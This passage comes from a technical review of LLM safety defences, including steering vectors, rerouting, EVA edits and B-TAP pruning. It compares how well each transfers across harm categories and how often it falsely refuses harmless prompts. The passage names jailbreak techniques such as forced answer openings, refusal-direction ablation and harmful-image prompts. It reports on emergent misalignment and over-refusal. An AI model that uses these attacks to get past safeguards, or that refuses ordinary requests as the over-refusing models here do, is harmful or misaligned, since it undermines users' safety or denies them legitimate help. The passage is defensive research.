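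One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference-in-means direction comes from the model's ordinary activations and so might have a more stable meaning. Hewitt disagrees, arguing that an average of activations is also an odd object and that trained vectors generally steer better. Hewitt does accept that some directions may be truly linear, and that someone might define a "natural" direction in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

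Hewitt also acknowledges that adding vectors and using linear probes work well in practice. Joad and colleagues' refusal experiments on Gemma are consistent with this. For every direction they tested, stronger steering led to more refusals of harmless prompts, with no sudden change to some unrelated behaviour. The counterexamples prove that a direction's meaning can change with its strength, but not that this happens with the refusal directions developers use.

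Hewitt advises judging an intervention by testing its effects thoroughly instead of by what its direction supposedly represents. For defences that combine directions for several harm categories, this means testing the combinations as well as the individual directions. CAM-Steer, for example, might stop privacy violations and financial fraud when it uses each direction alone but fail when it blends the two.

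## Experiments that train on one harm category and test on another

Comparing directions can suggest that a defence will transfer from one kind of harm to another, and testing it on a category left out of training checks whether it does. Results from four studies, each with a different defence, differ on how far protection spreads.

### Rerouting one category at a time

Zou and colleagues normally use a mixture of harms to train their rerouted models, whose activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. In one experiment, they split the harmful training text into six categories and trained a separate version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. They then tested every version on all six categories and averaged the attack success rate over plain requests and five kinds of attack.

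Each version protected strongly against the category it was trained on. In the other categories, protection depended largely on how similar the test requests were to the training text. Versions trained on broad categories, such as general harm and illegal activities, protected against other harms better than versions trained on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

Variety might explain this advantage, since a model trained on many kinds of crime has less opportunity to learn clues specific to one. But a broad category may also include requests that belong in the held-out category, as a collection about illegal activities could easily include a few requests about breaking into computers. The filter that removed near-copies of the test requests would miss a request for the same crime in different words. If the broad categories also supplied more training examples, the extra data could explain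 part of the difference.

The weaker transfer from narrow categories is more informative because of the attacks used. On the undefended model, hand-written jailbreaks seldom worked, but forcing the opening words of the answer succeeded 84.9% of the time, and pushing activations away from refusal succeeded even more often. These two attacks contribute much of the average success rate, and both work by getting past refusal. Llama-3's existing refusals would not have stopped them, so a version with a low average in a new category must be disrupting harmful answers there.

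Zou and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they describe as having no trained refusal mechanism, and found the defence "relatively robust" to a change of harm category. The refusals in Llama-3's retain set may explain the difference between the two models, because preserving the activations on those refusals could also have protected some harmful processing in categories outside the training text. When the researchers left the refusals out of the full defence, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model became less capable. They did not test whether leaving out the refusals also improved transfer between categories.

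### Editing one category at a time

EVA edits a model's weights so that words with harmful intent lead to a refusal. Wang and colleagues made a separate edit for each HarmBench category except copyright. They tested these edits against an automated jailbreak on Llama-2-7B and an image-based attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts both images and text. In both models, editing for one category also lowered attack success in others.

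Before editing, the attacks succeeded on 42% of all HarmBench requests for Llama-2 and 38% for LLaVA. Edits that used every category lowered both figures to 0%. Llama-2 was a favourable choice for the test because it already refused more than most models in the study. Across three attacks and four datasets, the average success rate on unedited models was 23% for Llama-2, 82% for Vicuna-7B and 86% for Mistral-7B. Single-category edits to Vicuna or Mistral would have shown whether the transfer depends on strong existing refusals.

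Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a shared representation of malicious intent. As evidence, they plotted the keys, the internal patterns that EVA edits, and found that keys from different harm categories overlapped. However, the plots show only the two dimensions along which the keys vary most. The categories could still differ in other dimensions, and classifiers can identify the category of harm from a model's activations.

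EVA's use of a single target may also help its protection spread across harm categories. The method directs every harmful word toward the same short refusal, so an edit for cybercrime and an edit for misinformation strengthen the same response. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues compared the single refusal with refusals tailored to each request. The attack success rate was 54.5% without a defence, 21.3% with tailored refusals and 0.8% with the single refusal. They suggest that a small edit can enforce one response more reliably than many different ones.

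An edit that works across subjects can still work poorly against other kinds of attack. When Wang and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-VL-7B using only images of harmful words, the success rate of attacks with such images fell from 40% to 0%, but the rate for attacks that combined the words with a harmful picture fell only from 51% to 40%.

### A direction from five categories of image prompts

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a model answer when it would have refused the text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, propose to undo the part of the image's effect that leads to an answer. They use HADES, a dataset of 750 harmful prompts about animals, finance, privacy, self-harm and violence. From it they take 50 prompts that the model answered and 50 that it refused, and compare the average activations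 at each layer:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{refused}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \big(h_{\text{with image}} - h_{\text{text only}}\big) \cdot d$$

The direction $d$ points from refusing toward answering, and $s$ measures how far the image has moved the activation along $d$. If $s$ is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole movement, the method subtracts $s\,d$ from the activation before the model writes its first token.

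Suppose a request gives the activation $(2, 1)$ on its own and $(5, 3)$ with an image, and $d$ is $(1, 0)$. The image shifts the activation by $(3, 2)$, so $s$ is 3, which is about 0.83 of the shift's length. Subtracting $(3, 0)$ from $(5, 3)$ gives $(2, 3)$, which removes the shift toward answering and keeps the image's other effect.

This kind of direction has a good chance of working across kinds of harm because, as in AdaSteer, the subtraction compares only harmful prompts, so it mainly captures the difference between answering and refusing. But if the model answered mostly financial prompts and refused mostly violent ones, the direction would partly represent the difference between finance and violence.

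Wei and colleagues used the HADES direction on two other datasets with more categories, MM-SafetyBench with 13 and RedTeam2K with 16. These are the attack success rates before and after the defence, using images that combine a harmful picture with harmful words:

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% → 12.4% | 81.4% → 11.7% | 49.8% → 21.9% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% → 2.1% | 73.1% → 5.1% | 39.2% → 9.1% |

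On LLaVA, the defence stopped about 85% of the attacks that had previously succeeded on HADES and MM-SafetyBench, but only 56% on RedTeam2K. The gap was smaller on ShareGPT4V. The lower RedTeam2K figure might reflect harms outside the five HADES categories, or differences in how people wrote the prompts. MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K each mix many harms, some of which HADES covers, so these results show transfer to a wider mixture of harms but do not isolate any one new category.

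Wei and colleagues computed a direction separately from each of the three datasets, and these directions had cosine similarities above 0.7 in the layer they examined. The defence barely changed LLaVA's scores on three tests of general ability. But it corrects only the changes that an image causes, so it doesn't protect against text-only jailbreaks.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

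In the most carefully separated test of the four, the researchers deleted individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning, or B-TAP. They disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each weight $W_{ij}$ and each pair $x$ of a request and its answer, they computed a score:

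$$I(W_{ij}, x) = W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}, \qquad L(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model gives the harmful answer a high probability, and its derivative shows how the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I$, where the score $I$ is the weight times the derivative. If the weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.4, the score is −0.2, so deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.2 and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the derivative is +0.4, deleting the weight makes the harmful answer more likely, so B-TAP keeps the weight.

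The researchers averaged this score over 412 harmful answers. They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight with a strong effect in either direction may be important. B-TAP then deletes the weights in

$$S(p, q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) - S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

$S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that contribute most to harmful answers, and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ that matter most for ordinary ones. The minus sign means "in the first set but not the second". If weights 1 to 5 contribute most to harmful answers and weights 4 to 9 matter most for ordinary ones, B-TAP deletes weights 1, 2 and 3.

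The researchers deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Deleting the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmful answers less. When the researchers used B-TAP to target recall of trivia, harmful answers and factual accuracy declined together, so the method can't cleanly isolate every ability.

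For the category test, Orgad and colleagues had a language model label each AdvBench request with every category that applied. To test transfer from malware to privacy violations, they kept malware requests that did not also concern privacy, excluding, for example, requests for malware that steals personal data. They checked the selection by hand. They also removed requests involving malware from the privacy test set, which came from a separate benchmark, HEx-PHI. They tested a pair of categories only if at least 50 requests remained for choosing weights, because using fewer often damaged the model's general abilities.

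The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. Before each test, the researchers disabled the model's refusals and wrote the opening of its answer for it. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or useless answer and 1 to a detailed harmful one. For almost every pair of categories, removing the weights chosen from one substantially reduced harmful answers in the other. For example, removing the weights chosen from malware answers also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content.

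B-TAP also identified many of the same weights for different harm categories. The researchers measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index was substantial between malware and physical harm, and close to zero between a harm category and trivia questions.

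These results show that different harms share some of the weights a model uses to write harmful answers, but not that deleting those weights makes a model safe. Even when the researchers chose weights from the full mixture of harms, the harmfulness score under this severe test fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.13, and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.46. Under the longest version of a jailbreak that uses very long prompts, pruning reduced the score by more than 90% on both Qwen models but only from 0.425 to 0.239 on Llama. In one shorter version, the pruned Llama scored slightly higher than the original. Orgad and colleagues present the work as an insight into how models function rather than a defence ready for use.

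### The effect of alignment training

Pruning worked much better on models with safety training. When replies had a forced opening and pruning lowered scores on trivia questions by at most five percentage points, it reduced harmfulness by 92.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% on the same model before instruction training. Qwen models before instruction training were an exception, with reductions above 93%, but they already refused many requests.

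To see whether pruning does more than make a model refuse, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals and repeated the test. They allowed a loss of up to ten points on trivia questions:

| Model | Reduction in harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, without explicit safety training | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B after training on example answers | 38.5% |
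| OLMo-3-7B after preference training | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 95.6% |

The last three rows follow one model through successive stages of training. The large change came with preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training first adds refusal, then reduces the number of weights that produce harmful answers and makes them easier to separate from the rest. They acknowledge that the checkpoints also differ in total training, and that only a controlled experiment could identify the cause.

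The figures in the table come from AdvBench requests, as did the pruning data, so they show how separable harmful answers are from other abilities, not how well the defence transfers between categories. If alignment training produces the shared weights, the harms it covered probably affect which answers depend on them. The five categories in the transfer test are all common subjects of refusal training. A form of manipulation that developers never trained the model to refuse might depend on different weights, and pruning would then do less to stop it.

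Orgad and colleagues found one harmful behaviour, emergent misalignment, that seems to depend on different weights from those for harmful answers. It occurs when a model trained on narrow bad advice starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers studied bad advice about medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. Deleting weights identified from one of these topics often reduced the wider misbehaviour after training on another. Deleting the weights for harmful answers had a smaller and less consistent effect.

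### What pruning preserves and what it damages

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a pruned model can still recognise harm. They asked models whether a request was harmful and had them explain why. The pruned models often refused even these questions, so the researchers forced the opening of each answer to find out what the models could still do:

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before → after | Qwen2.5-14B before → after |
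|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests misidentified as harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The pruned models could still identify most harmful requests and give reasonable explanations. Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content and understanding it depend on largely separate weights. The small overlap between the weights they identified for the two abilities supports this. But the pruned Llama misjudged about a third of the harmless requests, so its understanding was partly damaged. Without a forced opening, both models refused at least 99% of the requests for an explanation, which would make them poor tools for content moderation.

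Pruning also left the underlying knowledge in place. Further training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the models' ability to give harmful answers, although a second judge rated the recovered answers as less useful to an attacker. Some were formatted as instructions but contained no workable detail.

Pruning also damaged the models' responses to harmless requests. The researchers wrote ordinary questions about financial advice, which is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% after. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but often apologised first, which neither had done before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter model began 73.0% of its responses with an apology, and the 32-billion-parameter model began 45.9% with one.

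This over-refusal and the transfer between harms may have the same cause. Deleting weights that many harms share can protect against a harm the developer never listed, but it can also make the model refuse harmless questions on related subjects. None of the five test categories concerned finance, and the general exams showed only a limited loss of ability. A transfer test that used only harmful requests would not have detected the over-refusal.

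### Why the studies disagree

The studies intervene in different parts of the model's processing. Rerouting changes activations on particular harmful text and is meant to leave other activations unchanged, so its limited transfer from cybercrime is unsurprising. EVA and the HADES direction mainly act on the choice between refusing and answering, which many harms share. Pruning targets the weights that produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusal by pruning five to seven consecutive layers, but no similarly short range reproduced the effect of pruning on harmful answers. A defence that strengthens refusal can therefore cover many harms by acting in one place, while one that disrupts the answers themselves may have to act on more of the model.

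They also report success differently. Zou and colleagues give the attack success rate that remains, whereas Orgad and colleagues give the percentage reduction in a harmfulness score. A defence might halve the rate in two categories, from 80% to 40% in one and from 10% to 5% in the other. A table of remaining rates would then suggest excellent protection in the second category, while a table of reductions would show the two as equal. The same caution applies to EVA in any category where attacks seldom worked before the edit.

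The judges add to the difficulty. A pruned model with its refusals disabled often produces repetitive nonsense, which StrongREJECT is designed to score as harmless. Zou et al. and Wang et al. used the HarmBench classifier, which can mistake such text for a harmful answer. Zou et al. checked its judgements by hand, which should have limited these errors.

Overlap between categories can't explain the strong transfer in the pruning study, because Orgad and colleagues removed overlapping requests from both the pruning and test sets. Overlap is more likely to explain the advantage of broad categories in the rerouting experiment. It may also have improved EVA's results, since HarmBench's general harm and illegal activities categories could each include requests that resemble those in other categories.

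Existing refusals probably helped EVA, which the researchers tested on a model that already refused well. They explain the pruning results less well, because Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals before testing. Rerouting doesn't seem to need them, since it transferred fairly well on Mistral. However, pruning did not separate harmful answers well from other abilities on a later version of Mistral. A finding about one defence on one model is therefore weak evidence about another defence, even on a closely related model.

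### Pairs of categories that these studies leave out

A study can test transfer between two harms only if it treats both as categories. The three studies with clearly listed categories overlap less than their number suggests:

| Harm | EVA | Pruning | HADES direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Cybercrime or malware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misinformation | Yes | No | No |
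| Harassment or hate speech | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical harm or violence | No category of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy violations | No category of its own | Yes | Yes |
| Financial harm | No category of its own | No | Yes |
| Self-harm | No category of its own | No | Yes |
| Psychological manipulation | No category of its own | No | No |

The rerouting experiment also used HarmBench requests, so it has the same gaps as EVA. So none of the four studies isolates transfer from chemical weapons to fraud, from cybercrime to fraud, or from misinformation to self-harm. Chemical weapons and misinformation appear together only in tests that use HarmBench.

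None of the studies has a category for psychological manipulation, so none measures transfer to it from other harms. One example from Orgad and colleagues is a request for ways to manipulate someone into suicide. The original model wrote a step-by-step guide, while the pruned model repeated a garbled warning. This is only one request, and the researchers had chosen which weights to prune using a mixture of harms.

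## Benchmark comparisons by harm category, including false refusals

A developer choosing between finished defences needs to know how well each works against each kind of harm and how many harmless requests it blocks. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues compared their own method, CAM-Steer, with nine other steering methods on seven harm categories from BeaverTails. They used 200 test prompts per category and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to judge the answers.

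### Ten steering methods on seven harms

The defence success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, were:

| Harm | No steering | CAA | SafeSteer | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer | K-Steering | CAM-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 71.5 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Drugs | 60.5 | 85.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 75.5 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 93.0 |
| Financial crime | 62.5 | 86.5 | 79.0 | 63.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 74.5 | 91.0 |
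| Privacy | 77.0 | 94.0 | 90.5 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 76.5 | 92.0 |
| Self-harm | 86.5 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 97.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.5 | 90.5 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 98.0 |
| Violence | 60.5 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 80.5 | 87.5 |
| Average | 72.4 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 77.1 | 77.7 | 92.7 |

CAA (contrastive activation addition) is a form of constant steering. K-Steering is a general method for controlling several properties of a model's output at once. The other three methods, also of this general kind, averaged between 72.8% and 78.8%.

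Without steering, Llama gave safe responses to 60.5% of the prompts about drugs and violence and 88.5% of those about sexual content. AlphaSteer improved the average rate of safe responses but didn't narrow the gap between the best and worst categories, which was 29.5 points. With CAM-Steer, the gap was 10.5 points.

Two methods with similar averages can protect against different harms. K-Steering and AlphaSteer both had an average success rate of about 77%, but K-Steering raised the rate on violence by 20 points and lowered it on self-harm by 16.5, while AlphaSteer changed the rate by only 3 points on violence and 1 on self-harm. A company whose users often discuss self-harm would have good reason to avoid K-Steering.

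SafeSteer's results varied across harm categories, even though Wang and colleagues gave it the correct category for every prompt. It raised the rate on hate from 71.5% to 91.0% but lowered the rate on sexual content from 88.5% to 75.5%. One possible reason is that SafeSteer is designed to give a safe answer on the same topic instead of refusing, so its answers can include more harmful detail. In one example about identity theft, its answer began with a caution and then described ways to commit fraud.

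The weak categories also depend on the model. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B-IT gave safe responses to 97.5% of violence prompts but only 84.5% of hate prompts. On Qwen3-8B, CAM-Steer averaged 3.1 points higher than AdaSteer, its closest competitor. This lead came from hate and privacy, where CAM-Steer was about 12 points ahead. AdaSteer was slightly ahead in four of the other five categories.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

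A different set of 200 prompts would have given somewhat different scores. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points at a rate of 60%, and just under 4 points at 93%. The margin for a difference between two scores is larger: the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Two scores near 60% must differ by almost 10 points for the gap to exceed its margin. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but all the methods answered the same prompts, so the true margins for differences are probably smaller.

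By this standard, the gap between Llama's strongest and weakest categories is real, as are the drops in SafeSteer's and CAST's scores on sexual content and in K-Steering's score on self-harm. CAST's lower average is borderline, because it is 3.3 points below the average without steering and the margin for 1,400 prompts is about 3.4 points.

CAM-Steer's average lead of 5.6 points over CAA is well outside the margin of 2.2. In individual categories, it clearly beat the best competitor on drugs and self-harm, and narrowly beat it on sexual content. Its results on hate, financial crime, privacy and violence were too close to the best competitor's to tell apart. On Gemma, it averaged only 0.2 points more than AdaSteer, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer either.

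Comparing each of ten methods against no steering in seven categories produces 70 differences. Even if none of the methods had any effect, three or four of these differences could exceed the margin by chance. Differences far above the margin are therefore more trustworthy than those that barely exceed it.

### Requests that combine several harms

Wang and colleagues also tested 628 BeaverTails prompts with two to five of the seven harm labels. The overall defence success rates were:

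| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.1% | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| CAA | 86.0% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| SafeSteer | 72.5% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| CAST | 58.9% | 85.4% | 94.1% |
| AdaSteer | 73.9% | 85.0% | 96.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 72.9% | 83.6% | 94.3% |
| K-Steering | 84.1% | 78.2% | 95.4% |
| CAM-Steer | 87.7% | 88.9% | 97.0% |

On Llama, five of the ten methods scored lower than the unsteered model, but only CAST did so by more than the margin of error. K-Steering's score on Qwen also fell by more than the margin. On Gemma, which already handled nearly all the prompts safely, none of the methods made a measurable difference.

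CAM-Steer had the highest score on all three models. But on Llama, its lead over CAA was 1.7 points, less than half the margin of error. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt CAM-Steer's directions from different random samples, one version scored 86.0%, the same as CAA. The evidence that blending directions helps with mixed requests is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests.

A method can address one harm in a request and miss another. In one example, a prompt combined suicide with firearms. CAA and AdaSteer both began with crisis support but then gave dangerous information about the weapon. CAM-Steer offered support and withheld that information.

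Unsteered Llama responded safely to 73.0% of prompts with two harm labels, 78.0% with three and 79.0% with four, possibly because requests with more labels are more obviously harmful. Only 28 prompts had five labels, so a single answer changes the five-label score by 3.6 points.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Wang and colleagues configured the competing methods themselves, as the developers of earlier steering methods did. They took some care to be fair, choosing every method's settings on the same held-out prompts and favouring the highest average defence success rate. Poor configuration could still explain some surprising results. For example, CAST adds a refusal vector, which should not make a model help with more harmful requests, but it appears to have done so on Llama.

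Using GPT-4.1-mini as the only judge introduces another kind of error, which the margins above do not include. A short refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but it is harder to judge whether a long, on-topic answer, the kind SafeSteer is meant to produce, contains any harmful detail. If the judge is stricter with such answers, the comparison favours methods that refuse outright.

The comparison also omits misinformation. Wang and colleagues tested CAM-Steer alone on the seven remaining BeaverTails categories, using Qwen3-8B and no directions built for those categories. The success rate on misinformation rose from 97.5% to 98.5%, or two prompts out of 200. Across all seven categories, it rose from 94.1% to 95.6%, slightly less than the margin of error. Qwen already handled these prompts so well that there was little room to detect transfer. Llama's starting rates were lower, so it would have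 been a more demanding choice.

### Category results for other defences

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, trained a separate safeguard for each of 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. Each safeguard is a small neural network that gives a positive score to safe activations and a negative score to unsafe ones. When a score turns negative during an answer, the method moves the activation back toward the safe side while changing it as little as possible. To enforce all the safeguards at once, it combines their scores $b_k$ for an activation $h$ into one:

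$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_k e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

The result is close to the lowest score. With $\kappa = 10$ and scores of 0.5 and −0.2, it is about −0.2, so one safeguard can trigger steering even if the others detect nothing.

Without safeguards, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts from all 14 categories. A single safeguard lowered this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%. Since each safeguard's own category supplied only one fourteenth of the test prompts, most of the improvement must have come from categories it was not trained on. The harmful rate alone doesn't show whether the safeguards detect harm in general or make the model more cautious about everything.

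Zou and colleagues broke down their image results by category, comparing rerouting with a written safety instruction. The instruction gave no protection against manipulated images, and 96.2% of requests still received harmful answers. With rerouting, the rate was 22.9% for illegal activity, 18.5% for fraud, 18.2% for physical harm, 6.7% for privacy violations and 0% for hate speech. Protection appears uneven, but the samples were small. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 35 requests for illegal activity and 15 for privacy, so one more harmful answer would have doubled the privacy rate.

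### False refusals of harmless look-alikes

Defences can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Joad and colleagues found that stronger steering along refusal directions tends to increase both correct and false refusals. A defence may therefore appear to cover many harm categories because it makes the model refuse more requests of every kind.

Wang and colleagues tested for false refusals on Llama with 200 harmless prompts from XSTest. CAA, which ranked second on safety, reduced the share of prompts the model answered from 94.5% without steering to 85.0%. CAM-Steer, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer each raised it slightly.

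In their independent test, Canesse and colleagues obtained nearly opposite results with some of the same methods on the same model. The results from the two studies were:

| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails prompts handled safely (Wang) | XSTest prompts answered (Wang) | Harmful prompts refused (Canesse) | Harmless look-alikes answered (Canesse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 72.4% | 94.5% | 31.2% | 97.1% |
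| Constant steering | 87.1% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 47.8% |
| CAST | 69.1% | 97.5% | 81.5% | 70.8% |
| AdaSteer | 79.4% | 98.5% | 88.5% | 65.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.1% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 73.8% |

The two teams computed the constant steering vector differently, so that row is only a rough comparison. The unsteered model also scores much lower in Canesse and colleagues' study because they tested it on requests that Llama had answered harmfully.

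CAST appears ineffective but causes few false refusals in the study by Wang and colleagues, whereas Canesse and colleagues found it effective but prone to false refusals. The way the teams chose settings would predict the reverse, since Canesse and colleagues counted mistakes on harmless prompts and Wang and colleagues looked only at harmful ones. For harmless test prompts, Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a fixed list, while Canesse and colleagues matched look-alikes to each harmful request. A steering method can learn to answer familiar kinds of harmless prompts and still wrongly refuse these closer matches.

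AlphaSteer's false refusals on Llama came mostly from prompts that copied the structure of a harmful request, while alarming words alone had little effect. AdaSteer also refused many prompts because of alarming words. CAST's errors came more from structure on Llama but more from words on Gemma-3-4B.

The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model. With AlphaSteer, it refused 79.7% of harmful prompts, the highest rate of any method, but it answered only 74.8% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.6%. With constant steering, which caused the most false refusals on all four smaller models, it still answered 94.5% of those harmless prompts but refused only 62.5% of the harmful ones.

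BarrierSteer's strength setting shows the same trade-off within one method. Without steering, an attack that adapts to defences succeeded against Qwen2-1.5B 62% of the time, and the model refused 27.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Tran and colleagues' chosen strength lowered attack success to 24.8% and raised over-refusal only slightly, to 29.4%. A strength 100 times greater lowered attack success to 2.7%, but the model refused 76.9% of the harmless prompts, and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. The extra strength made almost no difference against ordinary attacks, which already succeeded less than 1% of the time at the weakest setting.

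### Rerouting on WildChat and OR-Bench

Estimates of how much rerouting increases false refusals differ widely. Zou and colleagues tested it on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat. With rerouting, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which has stricter refusal training, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

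Later in 2024, outside researchers tested the released Llama model on OR-Bench's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused 38.5% of them, compared with 4% for the original Llama. The researchers also repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and found a smaller increase in refusals, from 5.5% to 9%, in line with Zou and colleagues' result. The two benchmarks therefore seem to measure different things.

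Most WildChat requests are clearly either harmful or harmless. The outside researchers read the refusals and found that many were unrelated to danger. For example, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked the user to clarify a vague request. This explains why Claude 3 Opus refused more WildChat requests than the rerouted Llama but far fewer OR-Bench prompts, of which Claude refused 9%.

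Both results for Llama can be correct. Suppose that one in ten ordinary requests resembles an OR-Bench prompt, and that rerouting adds 34.5 points of refusals on those and none elsewhere. The overall refusal rate would then rise by about 3.5 points, close to what Zou and colleagues measured. The average user would notice little, but someone who often asks about medicines, security or crime prevention would be refused much more often.

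The outside researchers suspected that rerouting had made the model react to alarming words. For instance, it refused a request for help with Covid that included the phrase "without breaking the law". But a commenter on their results pointed out that the model also refused a euphemistic question about killing someone, so it was not just matching keywords. Another commenter questioned whether refusing suspiciously worded requests was a flaw. That depends on the deployment, but a defence can become safer by refusing more borderline requests without getting better at recognising harm.

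Results on other harmless prompts are mixed. When Tran and colleagues trained their own rerouted models, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 28.0% to 34.5% on Gemma-2-9B but fell from 20.4% to 16.3% on Ministral-8B. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that rerouting had a false-refusal rate of 16.5% on Llama-3-8B, lower than four other safety methods. On Mistral, rerouting's rate was 27.0%, compared with 8.5% for the paper's proposed method.

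Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and also checked for improbable text, which would catch much of the nonsense that a rerouted model can produce instead of refusing.

### Training that reduces over-refusal

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked for the cause of false refusals in the activations. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary harmless ones. The probes classified most of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, which resemble malicious ones, as malicious. Training that disrupts the activations on malicious prompts is therefore likely to affect these harmless prompts too.

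They made two changes to rerouting. The first reduces the influence of harmful training examples that most resemble falsely refused prompts. They average the activations on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts to get a vector $H$, then give each harmful example $x_i$ in a training batch the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\cos(h(x_i),\,H)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(h(x_j),\,H)/\tau}}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is the example's activation, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. If two examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 with $H$, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.31 and 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, the first example has almost no influence.

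Second, Zhang and colleagues change the examples of refusals that rerouting tries to preserve. Normally, each refusal comes directly after a harmful request. They insert the beginning of a harmful answer between the two, so that the model learns to decide with more context instead of refusing at the first suspicious word.

They tested the result on three sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, including a particularly difficult part of OR-Bench:

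| Model and defence | Attack success | PHTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | FalseReject refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 13.7% | 11.3% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouting | 7.5% | 14.7% | 74.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, modified rerouting | 8.6% | 12.3% | 39.0% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 46.1% | 4.3% | 14.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral-7B, rerouting | 9.3% | 19.8% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
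| Mistral-7B, modified rerouting | 12.2% | 6.8% | 27.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 18.1% | 3.2% | 18.8% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerouting | 16.9% | 3.8% | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, modified rerouting | 17.1% | 3.7% | 17.9% | 22.9% |

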